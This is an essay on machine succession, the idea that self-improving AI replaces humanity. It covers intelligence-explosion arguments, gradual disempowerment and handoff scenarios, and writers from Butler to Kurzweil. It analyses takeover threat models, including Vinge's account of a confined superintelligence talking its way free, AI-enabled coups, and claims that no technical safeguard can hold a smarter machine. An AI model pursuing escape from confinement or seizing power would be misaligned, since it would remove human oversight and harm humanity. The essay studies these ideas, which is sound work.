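# Machine succession: the idea that self-improving AI will replace humanity as the main bearer of intelligence and purpose

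## What it means for machines to succeed humanity

Machine succession is the idea that machines will replace humans as the main holders of intelligence, power and purpose, whether or not any humans survive the change. The idea is older than the computer. Samuel Butler published "Darwin among the Machines" in a New Zealand newspaper in 1863. The version most debated now goes back to the statistician I. J. Good, who observed in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1966) that designing machines is intellectual work, so a machine that surpassed people at all intellectual work could also design better machines than people can. Many who take succession seriously fear it, but successionists hold that it would be good, or that people should welcome it.

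*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) reports that, as of December 2026, AI systems write most of the code inside the companies that build them and complete research tasks that take human experts hours to days. AI has also proved that solutions to a version of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, can blow up in finite time. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), written mostly by researchers at Google DeepMind, lists this proof among several recent results. People still supervise most AI research closely. At Anthropic, a leading developer, for example, AI completed 26% of research and development work in August with only high-level supervision.

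### Four claims

Someone who expects machines to succeed humanity usually believes four separate things:

- The design claim: machines come to match people at designing machines.
- The speed claim: once they do, machines improve quickly.
- The power claim: power and resources pass from people to machines.
- The purpose claim: the purposes of machines, and no longer those of people, shape the future.

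The design claim covers only AI research and engineering, which means thinking of an experiment, writing the code, running it and judging the result. A machine could do all that and still be unable to raise children or win elections.

In recursive self-improvement, AI systems help build better AI systems, which then do the same. Chan and colleagues describe AI systems that get better at research as equivalent to a larger and faster research staff, which produces better systems that enlarge the staff again. If this loop compresses years of progress into months or less, the result is an intelligence explosion.

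Much of the current debate is about a software-driven intelligence explosion, which would come from better algorithms, data and code without more or better chips. Forethought's *Three types of intelligence explosion* also describes one in which AI must improve chip technology too, and another in which it must improve both chip technology and chip production. The software-driven kind would probably come first, because a company can put an improved model to work on research almost at once, while chip factories take years to build. Hardware still matters, because experiments use compute, the computing hardware and running time that developers need to train, test and operate AI systems.

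Superintelligence is the usual name for the product of the self-improvement loop, a machine or system of machines that far surpasses the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. Genewein and colleagues use a stricter definition. Their superintelligence reliably outperforms tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem with 2010 technology, and it needs perhaps a tenth of the time. A program that is superhuman only at Go or only at predicting protein structures does not qualify. A superintelligence would not be omnipotent, because physics and the theory of computation limit any machine. Genewein and colleagues decline to promise that it could cure aging or restore the climate.

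### Two meanings of "singularity"

Many writers call some or all of this "the singularity", a word that has caused much confusion. Sandberg (2009), in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, collected nine meanings, one of which, a shift in which posthuman or artificial intelligences take humanity's place, is close to succession. Confusing a futurist's sense of the word with a mathematician's does the most harm.

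In futurist writing, the singularity is the point after which superhuman intelligence makes human affairs unpredictable. The novelist and computer scientist Vernor Vinge popularized this sense. In mathematics, the relevant kind of singularity occurs when a quantity grows without bound in finite time.

Exponential growth, at any rate, never reaches infinity in a finite time. A quantity that grows at a steady 10% a year just keeps doubling about every seven years. But suppose the growth rate also starts at 10% a year and rises in proportion to the quantity, so that dX/dt = gX². The first doubling then takes five years, the second two and a half, and the third one and a quarter. The intervals add up to ten years, so X passes every finite value within ten years. Sandberg discusses the general form, dX/dt = gX^φ, where X is knowledge. Growth is exponential when φ equals 1 and reaches infinity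 in a finite time when φ is greater than 1.

Hardly anyone expects growth to become literally infinite. Genewein and colleagues note that in finite systems, frictions usually bend a curve heading for infinity into an S-shape long before the critical date. The futurist's singularity is unaffected, since it requires only machines intelligent enough to make prediction impossible. Sandberg complains that critics dismissed the whole idea as unphysical because they had the mathematical sense in mind. It is equally easy to make the opposite mistake and assume that superhuman machines will arrive in a particular year because a curve fitted to past data reaches infinity then. In a 2007 essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Eliezer Yudkowsky made the related complaint that people who extend today's trends smoothly to 2099 cannot also hold that superhuman intelligence makes the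 future unpredictable.

### Where the chain can break

Each of the four claims can be true while the next is false.

Machines could design machines as well as people do and still improve slowly. Chan and colleagues list four frictions that could slow them. Discoveries get harder as researchers use up the easy ones. Experiments need compute and data, which may not grow as fast as the supply of artificial researchers. Some tasks may be hard to automate and hold up all the others. And some steps take time. A large training run can last three months or more, no matter who or what designed it, which sets a minimum for the generation time, the time needed to go once around the loop.

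Researchers account for discoveries getting harder over time with a number called the returns to research effort, or r. It is the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. If machines do all the research, progress accelerates when r is above 1 and slows when r is below 1.

Rapid AI improvement might leave power with humans, though perhaps with very few of them. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* describes how a leader could replace soldiers, officials and workers with AI systems loyal to that leader alone. Dictators have always needed many other people to cooperate, and such systems would remove that need. Most of humanity would then lose power to other humans rather than to machines. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that even very capable systems might change the world slowly, because experiments, supply chains and regulation all take time.

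If machines ran the companies, commanded the armies and allocated the money, whether human purposes still shaped the future would depend on alignment, the degree to which an AI system pursues the aims its makers or users intend. With good enough alignment, people would still get the future they wanted even if machines managed nearly everything.

A chain of this many uncertain claims is less likely to be true than any single claim in it. Someone who gives each claim an 80% chance, assuming the earlier ones hold, should give the whole chain about 41%. But succession could still happen if the speed claim is false. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could lose their influence without an intelligence explosion. Firms and governments would replace people with AI step by step, because those that held back would lose out to those that did not. The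 power and purpose claims could then both come true at an ordinary pace.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios, points out that they all assume uninterrupted progress in AI. These scenarios don't require an intelligence explosion, but they still need machines to keep improving until they can do most human work better or more cheaply than people.

### Who thinks, and whose aims decide

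The gap between power and purpose is easier to see if we distinguish the main carrier of intelligence, who does most of the thinking, from the main carrier of purpose, whose aims determine what happens. Humans have been both for as long as they have existed.

In ordinary life, intelligence and purpose often come from different people. A lawyer who drafts a will does nearly all the thinking, but the client decides who gets the house. Similarly, a baby cannot plan a meal, yet the household organizes its day around the baby's needs. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, used the example of a baby at a conference in August 2025. Fortune (2025) reported that he called mother and baby the only model we have of a more intelligent thing being controlled by a less intelligent one, and urged developers to build something like maternal care into AI. The comparison also reveals a danger, since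 the baby's needs come first because the mother cares about them, and the baby can do very little if she stops caring.

In the sense used here, a machine's purpose is whatever outcome its behavior steers toward, so it can have a purpose without being conscious. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) defends his orthogonality thesis, that a mind's intelligence places almost no limit on what its final goals could be. If he is right, we can't infer a machine's goals from its intelligence alone, and machines could do most of the thinking while people still set the aims. The thesis covers only which minds are possible, so we can't use it to estimate which ones companies are likely to build.

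Formal authority is a poor guide to who carries purpose. Kokotajlo (2026), in *Types of Handoff to AIs*, imagines a child king who leaves the kingdom to a trusted Grand Vizier. The king's word is still law, but anyone who wants to know whether the kingdom will invade its neighbor should study the Vizier's mind. That would be true even if the Vizier were perfectly loyal, doing the thinking but wanting only what the king wants. A more revealing test is whether the kingdom would change course if the king's wishes changed, which would show whether he still carries purpose or only holds the title.

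### What could become of people

Predictions about the fate of humans fall into four groups.

Extinction, meaning that no humans remain, is the easiest to define. Chan and colleagues name it as an extreme result of losing control over AI systems. Machines could cause extinction without attacking anyone. Kulveit and colleagues describe how machines might outcompete people for land, energy and raw materials.

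People who survive the loss of their influence could live in comfort or in poverty. Kulveit and colleagues use the term relative disempowerment for a world in which people keep their wealth, and may even grow richer, while their share of economic influence shrinks toward zero. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to meet basic needs even though the economy is rich. Either could result from a sudden seizure of power or from gradual disempowerment, the step-by-step loss of influence as AI takes over work and decisions. Kulveit and colleagues consider even relative disempowerment an enormous loss, because people could no longer direct resources toward goals they chose. Gradual disempowerment could happen without any machine planning it. The economy might end up devoted to vast calculations that serve no human goal, and it might be unclear whose purposes had replaced human ones.

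In a deliberate handover, people transfer governing or economic decisions to AI systems in the hope of serving human interests. That hope separates handover from successionism. Kokotajlo, who prefers the word "handoff", distinguishes handing off trust from handing off decisions. People have handed off trust once AI systems could seize control if they tried, and decisions once the systems make the important choices in practice, even if a human committee still signs them. *Three thoughts on civilisational handoff* (2026) adds that a company, a government, a coalition of governments or humanity as a whole might do the handing over. It also says the AI systems might later hand decisions back, so it advises against dismantling human institutions. One reader replied that keeping the institutions would not be enough, since officials who only review machines' proposals will lose the ability to make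 decisions themselves. A successful handover would move most of the thinking and much of the power to machines but leave purpose with people, so it would be at most a partial succession.

In a merger, people would join with machines, for instance through direct links between brains and computers, until the result was neither an ordinary human nor a separate AI. Vinge (1993), in *Technological Singularity*, thought the best anyone could ask for was that humans would become "their own successors". But he doubted that a mind that had grown so far could have much fellow-feeling for the person it once was. If such a mind shapes the future, people may reasonably disagree about whether AI has replaced humanity as the main bearer of purpose.

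### The kinds of evidence

Nine kinds of evidence bear on machine succession, and few of them reach all four claims.

| Kind of evidence | Claims it bears on |
|---|---|
| Older texts, from Samuel Butler to Ray Kurzweil | All four, but only as predictions and the reasons for them |
| Long-run trends in growth and technology | Speed |
| Conceptual argument about machines that design better machines | The step from design to speed |
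| Mathematical models of self-improvement and the data behind them | Speed |
| Tests of AI systems and company records of AI doing research | Design, with some early signs about speed |
| Forecasts and surveys | Mainly design and speed, with some questions about what happens to people |
| Analyses of how machines could replace people | Power and purpose |
| Moral argument | None directly; it concerns whether the purpose claim, if true, would describe a loss |
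| Stated positions of AI developers and their critics | Power and purpose, so far as these depend on what people choose to hand over |

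## What writers from Samuel Butler to Ray Kurzweil predicted for humans

Between 1863 and 2005, a handful of novelists, mathematicians and engineers made most of the predictions that later debates about machine succession build on. Nearly all expected machines to overtake people. They disagreed far more about whether people should mind and what would happen to them afterward.

### Butler's two theories of the machine

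Samuel Butler was 27 and living in the back country of New Zealand when The Press printed his letter *Darwin Among the Machines* in June 1863, under the name "Cellarius". The letter extended Darwin's *On the Origin of Species*, then less than four years old, to machinery. Plants had developed out of the mineral world and animals had followed plants, so Butler suggested that machines might be the next kingdom. People keep and copy the machines that serve them, and he thought this shaped machines as natural selection shapes living things. He expected machines to acquire, over the ages, a self-regulating power that would do for them what intellect does for humans. He also expected them to surpass us in character as well as strength, since a machine feels no envy or greed.

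People would then be to machines what horses and dogs are to people. Butler thought we might be better off that way, and that machines would have reason to treat us kindly because they depend on us to build, fuel and repair them, much as we depend on our livestock. He saw that this reason might not last, since it would hold only until machines could reproduce without help, and he thought people wanted nothing more than to make that possible. He ended by calling for war to the death against every machine, and said that any objection that this was impossible would prove that people were already slaves.

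Nine years later Butler worked the letter into *Erewhon*, a novel about a country that has destroyed its machines. The narrator translates *The Book of the Machines*, the treatise that persuaded the country to do so. The treatise argues that the danger lies in how fast machines are turning into something else, not in any existing machine, and that the most advanced ones should be destroyed while they are still harmless. It rejects the hope that human moral influence will keep machines in order, arguing that it will never be safe to put much trust in a machine's moral sense.

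Butler repeats the case for domestication in a later chapter, *The Machines*, but attributes it to people the treatise's author despises. They say that the change will be too gradual to hurt anyone's pride, and that most people will accept any arrangement that gives them better food and clothing for less money. Kulveit and colleagues describe a similar mechanism in their account of gradual disempowerment. The treatise's author says that the thought of anything surpassing his race fills him with horror, but he doesn't show that domesticated humans would be unhappy. He says he would likewise lose all self-respect if he believed that even his remotest ancestors were not human. Readers who accepted Darwin already believed this about their own ancestors, so they could turn the machine-breaker's objection against him.

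Destroying the machines goes badly too. The treatise warns that suddenly ending steam power would be like doubling the population without adding any food. The Erewhonians still abolish everything invented in the previous 271 years, and the civil wars that follow nearly ruin the country.

One Erewhonian writer took the other side, arguing that machines are extra limbs that people keep outside their bodies. A spade lengthens the forearm, and a train is a foot that five hundred people can own at once. If that is right, machines can't replace us, because they are part of us. His only serious worry was that machines would protect weak bodies from competition until the human body withered away, leaving a mind attached to machinery. Many later writers who expected people to merge with machines were, in effect, developing this theory.

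Butler seems to have taken the prediction that made him famous less seriously than his other view of machines, as limbs. Popova, in *Darwin Among the Machines* (2022), treats the letter as prophecy and judges that he seems to have been right on every count. But in the prefaces to *Erewhon*, Butler denied that the machine chapters made fun of Darwin, whom he admired, and described them as an example of "the specious misuse of analogy", directed at a book he would not name. He also recalled a second newspaper article, which presented machines as limbs and led him to a theory of life that he still thought sound in 1901.

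### Turing and Good

Alan Turing applied the idea of machine succession in *Erewhon* to digital computers in two BBC radio talks. The first, *Can Digital Computers Think?*, aired on May 15, 1951, and again on July 3. In it, Turing mainly defended the view that it is not altogether unreasonable to call digital computers brains. He also asked where people would stand if a machine came to think better than they did. Even if people kept such machines subservient, perhaps by switching off the power at strategic moments, he thought humans would feel greatly humbled as a species. He said people didn't worry about pigs or rats overtaking them, though this was possible in principle, because the animals' intelligence had hardly changed in all the time humans had known them. Turing considered the danger from machines much closer, though he allowed up to a thousand years for it.

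He gave the second talk, *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory (c.1951)*, on a discussion program called *The '51 Society*, whose regular panel included the mathematician Max Newman and the philosopher Michael Polanyi. He went further than in the first talk, saying that machines would soon outstrip us because they would not die and could sharpen their wits by talking to each other. Intellectuals would fear for their jobs, probably wrongly, because they would have plenty to do trying to understand what the machines were saying. Turing said we should expect the machines to take control at some stage, in the way Butler described, but he did not say what they would do with that control.

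Scholars disagree about how seriously to take Turing's predictions. Jack Copeland, who edited a 2004 collection of Turing's papers, called them comic-strip stuff. Diane Proudfoot has described them as gentle mockery, with a serious point, of people who panic about AI. Bernardo Gonçalves thinks both underrate Turing. He reads Turing's talks as satire of intellectuals who would sacrifice independent thought to keep their power. In his interpretation, Turing hoped machines would turn such people into ordinary people and help spread power more widely. On this reading, the losers would be a particular class, not humanity as a whole.

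Gonçalves's best evidence that Turing was serious is that the same argument appears in his writings in every year from 1947 to 1951. But Turing's friend Robin Gandy remembered him reading parts of his 1950 paper on machine intelligence aloud with a smile and sometimes a giggle. We can't check the tone of Turing's broadcasts because, as The Aperiodical notes, no recording of his voice survives. The two kinds of evidence are compatible, since Turing could have believed the prediction and still enjoyed how much it annoyed people. The evidence for a hidden political program is weaker because it depends on reading a good deal into brief remarks.

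I. J. Good, who had worked with Turing on breaking German codes during the Second World War, finished his paper on the ultraintelligent machine in 1964. It begins, "The survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultra-intelligent machine." Good assumed that such a machine could design still better ones, and inferred that it would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

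That condition is harder to meet than it looks. Good assumes that people will not know how to control the machine and will have to ask it. They would then need a reliable way to tell whether its advice was honest, and if they had one, they would already have solved much of the problem of controlling it.

Good also cited an estimate that the economist John Maynard Keynes had been worth at least £100 billion to the world, and suggested that the machine might be worth a million times as much, a "megakeynes". He added that he was unsure whether this value would be positive or negative. The machine would give humanity a good chance of surviving indefinitely, but there was also "the opposite possibility, that the human race will become redundant". He mentioned redundancy only briefly before discussing whether a machine could feel pain and whether people should dismantle it once it became obsolete.

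Good later changed his mind about the outcome. In 1998 the IEEE Computer Society gave him an award and asked him for a biography, which he wrote in the third person. Nobody read it out at the ceremony. *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, an excerpt from Barrat's book on the dangers of AI, describes how Good's longtime assistant, Leslie Pendleton, gave Barrat a copy after Good died. In it Good quotes his old opening sentence, explains that he wrote it during the Cold War, and says that he now suspects "survival" should be "extinction". He compared humans to lemmings and thought international competition would make it impossible to stop the machines from taking over.

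Good was 82 when he wrote these few playful lines, and he says only that he "suspects" this outcome, so they are weak as a forecast. His reason is more interesting. His earlier optimism depended on the machine being docile, and a country that fears its rivals has little time to check whether it is. He could therefore reverse his prediction for humans without changing his view of what the machine would be able to do.

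### Moravec's pensioners and Vinge's prisoner

Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, described life after machines take over in much more detail in *Mind Children* (1988). He treated succession as a contest between two kinds of inheritance, genetic and cultural. Culture changes far more quickly than genes, and humans already store it largely outside their bodies, in libraries and computers, but it still needs people to maintain it. Moravec predicted that once machines can maintain, reproduce and improve themselves, they will be able to carry on culture alone, and human DNA will be "out of a job". He wrote that the human race would then have lost its place to "its own artificial progeny", but insisted that this was not oblivion.

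In *Robots Inherit Human Minds*, Moravec (1994) predicted that robots would first take over farming and manufacturing, while humans earned their living by providing services to one another. That economy would soon run short of money, because robots don't spend wages on services. Profits would accumulate with the owners of the robot industries until voters rebelled. Moravec proposed taxing the robot companies and extending the American social security system to give what he called the original-model human race a long, comfortable retirement, with the retirement age gradually falling until it approached birth.

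In Moravec's account, companies run themselves without human staff by about the middle of the century, but people still control them. As customers, people decide which companies earn enough to survive, and as voters they set the taxes, since robots never get the vote. People also write the law into each company's software so that it has no desire to cheat, and law-abiding companies join forces against any that go wrong. Moravec did not think this was cruel. He argued that enslaving a human means fighting inherited needs, but engineers can build a robot to enjoy the role.

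Moravec would let humans perfect their bodies and minds within ordinary human limits, but anyone who wanted to become a robot or go far beyond those limits would have to leave Earth. They would give up their vote, their income and their legal standing as humans in return for enough money to set up a home in space. He called these emigrants "Exes", a name he also used for robot companies whose parent firms on Earth had failed.

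Exes would be free to redesign themselves, and nobody would make them obey the old laws. They would trade inventions and even whole personalities. Moravec thought most would behave decently, because an immortal being with a perfect memory has good reason to protect its reputation. But he also expected any that failed to keep up with their neighbors to be "eaten", with stronger ones taking their matter, energy and useful thoughts for their own purposes. He thought this might be the routine fate of humans who waited too long to leave Earth.

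Moravec predicted a handover on Earth and succession everywhere else. His plan is weakest at the border between the two, because he expected the economy in space to develop faster than Earth's. The pensioners would fall further behind their neighbors every year, in a solar system where those who fall behind get eaten. His remedy was to expand the companies' policing duties into a system of planetary defense. This would work only if machines that people had deliberately held back could deter machines without such limits. In his later book *Robot*, he promised people less. The Futurist's *Robots* (1999) summarized the book as predicting that people would own the robot companies only nominally and might end up like animals in a nature preserve, or like pets. Moravec did not lament this, because he regarded the machines as humanity's children.

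Vernor Vinge had much less faith in built-in laws. Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, listed four routes to superhuman intelligence:

- A computer could become "awake" and superhumanly intelligent.
- A large computer network could do so together with the people who use it.
- Links between people and computers could become so close that the users count as superhuman.
- Biologists could find ways to improve the human brain itself.

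Only the first of these requires a machine mind separate from people. Vinge believed that if superhuman intelligence was possible, no government could prevent it. He argued that every advance in automation brings such an economic and military advantage that a country that bans one only ensures that someone else gets it first.

Vinge also rejected two proposals for making such a machine safe. The engineer Eric Drexler had suggested confining it and examining its results before using them. Vinge compared this to locking a person at home, with limited access to outside data, under masters who think a million times more slowly. Over years of their own time, he argued, the prisoner could surely come up with "helpful advice" that would incidentally set them free. The other proposal was to build rules into the machine's mind, like Isaac Asimov's laws for his fictional robots. Vinge thought that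 any rules strict enough to be safe would make the machine clearly less able than an unrestricted one, so competitors would build the unrestricted one.

Vinge's story of the locked house shows clearly what a fast mind could do, but it is a weaker guide to what such a mind would want, because readers who imagine themselves locked in bring their own wish for freedom to the story. If Bostrom is right that almost any goal can go with almost any level of intelligence, a machine might be able to escape but have no reason to. Many goals would give it a reason, though, because a machine that wanted to change almost anything in the outside world could do more if it were free. Vinge also asserted, but did not show, that rules strict enough to make a machine safe would greatly reduce its ability.

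Moravec's robot companies have such rules, and he was sure they would work. He and Vinge disagreed more about politics than about engineering. Moravec imagined every company on Earth under the same laws and ready to punish any other that broke them, so no company could gain by dropping its rules. Vinge's scenario had rival countries and firms with no authority over them. If a single authority could bind everyone who builds these machines, much of Vinge's argument against rules would fail, but his argument against confinement would remain.

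Vinge named human extinction as one possible result but said it might not be the scariest. He compared other possibilities to the ways people use animals. He wrote that a world of superhuman minds would still have plenty of jobs for minds of about human ability, for example as parts of larger minds. Some of these minds might do nothing except process signals. Others might be very like people, but so single-mindedly devoted to their task that today they would belong in a mental hospital. None would be flesh and blood, but they might be the closest thing left to a human being. Unlike extinction, this outcome would leave something like us to suffer. It also differs from the comfortable domestication Butler described, in which humans would still be whole.

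The only comfort Vinge could offer was a principle he remembered hearing from Good in the 1960s, though he could never find the source. Good's "Meta-Golden Rule" was that we should treat our inferiors as we would like our superiors to treat us. Vinge admitted that most of his friends didn't believe in it, because the stronger party's gain is so hard to explain. He thought that if people could follow the rule themselves, that might at least suggest such kindness is possible.

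### Becoming the successor

Three of Vinge's four routes change or include people. He had hoped this would make them safer, but he ended up unsure. Amplifying the intelligence of individuals could create a sinister elite, and millions of years of evolution have led humans to treat competition as deadly, so a mind built from scratch might be kinder. Even his best case, in which humans become their own successors, troubled him. Such minds could copy parts of themselves and merge with others, and he thought our ideas of good and evil assume separate minds that stay much the same.

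Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, started from the limits of the body in *Will Robots Inherit the Earth?* (1994). Better medicine has lengthened the average life, but hardly anyone lives past about 115. The brain has limits too. Minsky cited experiments in which nobody could learn and retain more than about two bits of information per second. Someone who kept that up for twelve hours a day over a hundred years would take in about three billion bits, less than a compact disc holds.

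Minsky proposed replacing the human brain with artificial parts, piece by piece. Surgeons already replace worn-out organs with artificial ones, but a brain transplant would destroy the patient's identity. Engineers might first connect new devices through the thick bundle of nerves that joins the brain's two halves, and later replace every region. Minsky thought they would not need to copy each detail, because evolution has made every part of the brain insensitive to most of what happens inside the others. A replacement would only have to reproduce the original part's effects on the rest of the brain. Minds made this way could run a million times faster than ours, so half a minute would seem as long to them as a year does to us.

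Minsky concedes that we would be making ourselves into machines, but says it makes little sense to ask whether machines will replace us, as though "us" and "them" were separate. He concludes that robots will inherit the earth, "but they will be our children."

Minsky uses "our children" for two different cases. A woman who has replaced her brain over forty years could plausibly claim to be the same person, rather than anyone's child. A new mind that engineers design from the start has no human past, and Minsky asks how many of these we should make and who should decide what they are like. Calling them our children expresses a hope about how they will turn out. Neither case offers much to people who keep their original brains, and there might be many of them. When Minsky presented his ideas to several groups, at least three quarters of the people seemed to feel that human lives were already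 long enough, which worried him. His scientist friends mostly said that they could use several centuries.

The inventor Ray Kurzweil popularized the idea that humans would merge with machines in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005). He predicted that microscopic robots in the bloodstream would connect the brain to computers. The artificial part of each person's thinking would grow until it far outweighed the biological part, leaving no clear line between human and machine. Eventually, intelligence would spread out from Earth and turn the matter of the universe to its own use. Kurzweil welcomed all this and maintained that the resulting civilization would still be human, because he saw humans as the species that keeps trying to go beyond its limits.

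If everything that descends from us and keeps striving counts as human, then by definition machines can't replace humanity, whatever happens to people with ordinary bodies. Butler's Erewhonian could make the same argument about his extra limbs. But the definition leaves open who would own the land or make the laws, and whether someone who refused the implants could still earn a living.

Kurzweil was less optimistic about AI that develops separately from people. He accepted that no purely technical safeguard would hold, because a greater intelligence will always get around a lesser one's measures. Vinge's argument about the locked house is similar. Kurzweil mainly hoped that advanced AI would grow up inside human society and absorb its values, especially liberty and tolerance, so he wanted society to live up to those values in the meantime.

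Hugo de Garis, a researcher who tried to build artificial brains, expected people to go to war over whether to build machines that could replace them. In *The Artilect War* (2005) he predicted a conflict between "Cosmists", who want to build godlike machines that he called artilects, and "Terrans", who would rather kill the Cosmists than risk human extinction. A third group would try to become artilects themselves. The war would be fought with late twenty-first-century weapons and would kill billions. It could start before any artilect exists, so in his account the first great danger to people comes from other people. De Garis sided with the Cosmists but was open about how much the prospect frightened him. He assumes that everyone will divide over this one question and care enough to fight, and he offers little reason why governments would not agree to a treaty or a ban.

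### Succession as apocalypse

In *Apocalyptic AI* (2010), the religion scholar Robert Geraci compared the popular books of Moravec and Kurzweil with ancient Jewish and Christian apocalypses. The ancient authors felt alienated from a world they saw as dominated by evil. They believed that God would soon destroy that world and create a perfect one, where the faithful would live in new, purified bodies. Geraci found the same pattern in the technologists' books. There, the evils are the body, ignorance and death, evolution guarantees the outcome instead of God, and the saved leave their bodies and live on as software. He also argued that such promises bring prestige and money to robotics and AI research.

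Moravec and Vinge both draw on religious language and themes. Moravec reserves "the garden of earthly delights" for the meek and banishes from Earth those who eat of the tree of knowledge. He compares humans who bargain with an Ex over the terms of their absorption to Faust selling his soul. In *Mind Children*, he complains that our genes usually outlive us while too much of the mind dies. Vinge ends with the physicist Freeman Dyson's remark that God is what mind becomes when it has passed beyond our comprehension.

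Geraci's thesis explains the hopeful writers much better than it explains the idea of succession, because other writers fit the pattern badly. I. J. Good compared humans to lemmings and offered them no heaven. Vinge imagined captive minds with new bodies but no salvation. Turing told his listeners to expect humiliation and a lot of difficult reading.

The thesis that these predictions draw on an old and appealing story doesn't show whether they are true. A prediction made for bad reasons can still be right, so it has to be checked against the evidence. Whether machines can do AI research, or whether faster research would lead to faster progress, doesn't depend on whether the person asking wants to live forever. But the thesis should affect how much we trust these writers. If such a story can produce confidence without evidence, then the confidence of Moravec and Kurzweil is weaker evidence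 than it seems. We should be most careful with the parts that a hopeful author would want to be true, such as personal immortality and a happy ending for everybody.

### What the record of texts can establish

| Writer | What drives the change | What becomes of people | Attitude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Butler, 1863 letter | Machines evolve, with usefulness to people as the selecting force | Domestic animals, probably well treated | Calls for war on machines, in satire |
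| Butler, *Erewhon* | The same, or else machines grow as extra human limbs | Contented servants, or people with ever more limbs | Satirical; later drawn to the limb theory |
| Turing | Machines that never die and learn from one another | Humbled, and busy trying to understand the machines | Ironic, and possibly pleased |
| Good | Machines design better machines | Survival if the machine is docile, perhaps redundancy; in 1998, extinction | Hopeful, then gloomy |
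| Moravec | Culture no longer needs human carriers | A long retirement on Earth; transformation or absorption in space | Welcomes it |
| Vinge | Competition, along any of four routes | Extinction, use as components, or becoming the successors | Fearful and fascinated |
| Minsky | People replace their bodies and brains part by part | They become machines, alongside newly designed minds | Welcomes it |
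| Kurzweil | Accelerating technology joins brains to computers | Merger | Welcomes it |
| De Garis | People fight over whether to build godlike machines | Billions die in war; the survivors' fate depends on who wins | Sides with the builders, with dread |

The writers who expected machines to overtake us did not reach the idea independently, so their agreement is weaker evidence than their number suggests. Turing cited Butler. Good had discussed intelligent machines with Turing during the Second World War. Vinge quoted Good at length and relied on Moravec's estimates of computer power, and Minsky borrowed the phrase "mind-children" from Moravec.

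The texts are a good record of which arguments people had, and when. By 1872, when the machines he knew were things like steam engines and pocket watches, Butler had described a takeover too gradual for anyone to resist and had seen that a society dependent on machines can't easily give them up. The argument has survived many changes of technology since then, which could mean it is robust, though one could equally worry that it has never depended much on what the machines of the day could do.

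We can now check some of these writers' technical predictions. Good expected the first ultraintelligent machine to use vast artificial neural networks that learn from positive and negative reinforcement, which is a fair description of how developers build AI today. Moravec expected the fastest progress on the hardest problems to come from robots that learned to see and move, with general reasoning arriving last. Instead, the systems that now write software and prove theorems learned mostly from text, and they reached that level while capable household robots were still rare. The predictions about the fate of humans cannot be checked yet.

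## Long-run growth trends and the claim that the human era is a passing phase

Some writers support the idea of machine succession with lists of milestones and estimates of past population and economic output. They argue that great changes have come at shorter and shorter intervals, from the first cells to the first computers, and that the human era is one stage in this series. If each stage is much shorter than the last, ours may end soon.

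### Kurzweil's milestones

In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, Kurzweil (2001) argued that evolution speeds up because each stage produces better methods, which help to produce the next stage. In his account, when one method reaches its limits, another replaces it. He regarded technology as a continuation of biological evolution and applied the same law to both.

In Kurzweil's account, the first steps of life took billions of years. During the Cambrian explosion, when animals diversified rapidly, major changes took tens of millions of years. *Homo sapiens* developed over hundreds of thousands of years, and the first tools over tens of thousands. By 1000 CE a major change took a century or two, and by 2001 only a few years. Kurzweil plotted how long ago each milestone happened against the time until the next one. With logarithmic scales on both axes, the points fall close to a straight line.

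Kurzweil estimated that the rate of progress doubles every decade, and that the twenty-first century would see roughly 20,000 years of progress at the 2001 rate. A constant ten-year doubling time would give about 15,000 years, but he thought the acceleration was itself speeding up.

Kurzweil's best evidence comes from computing, where speed and price can be measured in standard units, unlike milestones. He plotted the speed per dollar of 49 machines and found that it doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years until 1966, and every year by 2001. In Edge's *The Intelligent Universe*, he conceded that the rate of major change is harder to measure and that people can dispute the assumptions in his charts, but he maintained that the trend holds.

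Hindsight distorts lists of historical milestones because we know recent events in much finer detail than distant ones. Someone who picks a few milestones from the last hundred years, a few from the last thousand and a few from the last ten thousand will find that the gaps shrink toward the present, whatever the true pace of change. A similar list compiled in 1900 would have shown history speeding up toward 1900. In *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil plotted fifteen lists from different sources and found much the same pattern. This makes it less likely that he picked milestones to suit his theory, but the lists were all compiled at roughly the same date, so they could share the same bias.

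Even a real doubling of innovation might not have the effect Kurzweil expected. In a 2005 discussion on Econlib, the economist Barkley Rosser pointed out that twice as many innovations need not make productivity grow twice as fast if research has diminishing returns. US incomes fit this point. In *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, Roodman (2020) notes that US output per person has grown remarkably steadily since 1820, by an average of 1.7% a year.

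### More people, more ideas

Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, used a quantity with a clear unit, the number of people alive, and offered a reason why its growth should accelerate. His simplest model makes two assumptions:

- Everyone has the same chance of inventing something, and everyone can use an invention once it exists. Technology, A, therefore grows at a rate proportional to population, p, so (dA/dt)/A = gp, where g is research productivity per person.
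- Population rises until income per person falls back to a fixed level, as Malthus believed. Better technology therefore supports more people rather than richer ones, and population grows in proportion to the growth of technology.

Together these give (dp/dt)/p = gp/(1 − α), where α measures how strongly output depends on labor, so doubling the population doubles its growth rate.

Kremer compared this prediction with population estimates going back a million years. In 10,000 BCE, the population was about 4 million and growing by 0.0045% a year. In 1800 it was 900 million and growing by 0.58%, and in 1960 it was 3 billion and growing by 2%. Across the whole series, annual growth was about half a percentage point higher for each extra billion people.

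Kremer also found a natural experiment. Around 10,000 BCE, melting ice raised the seas and cut off the Old World, the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and tiny Flinders Island from one another. The larger regions should have started with more people and so invented more. By 1500 the Old World had the most advanced technology, followed by the Americas, mainland Australia and Tasmania, while the people of Flinders Island had died out. The chance of getting this order at random is 1 in 120. But five regions are a small sample, and the larger ones also had more kinds of plants and animals to domesticate. When Kremer set his model to match the Old World's population density, it predicted only about a sixth of the estimated density for the Americas.

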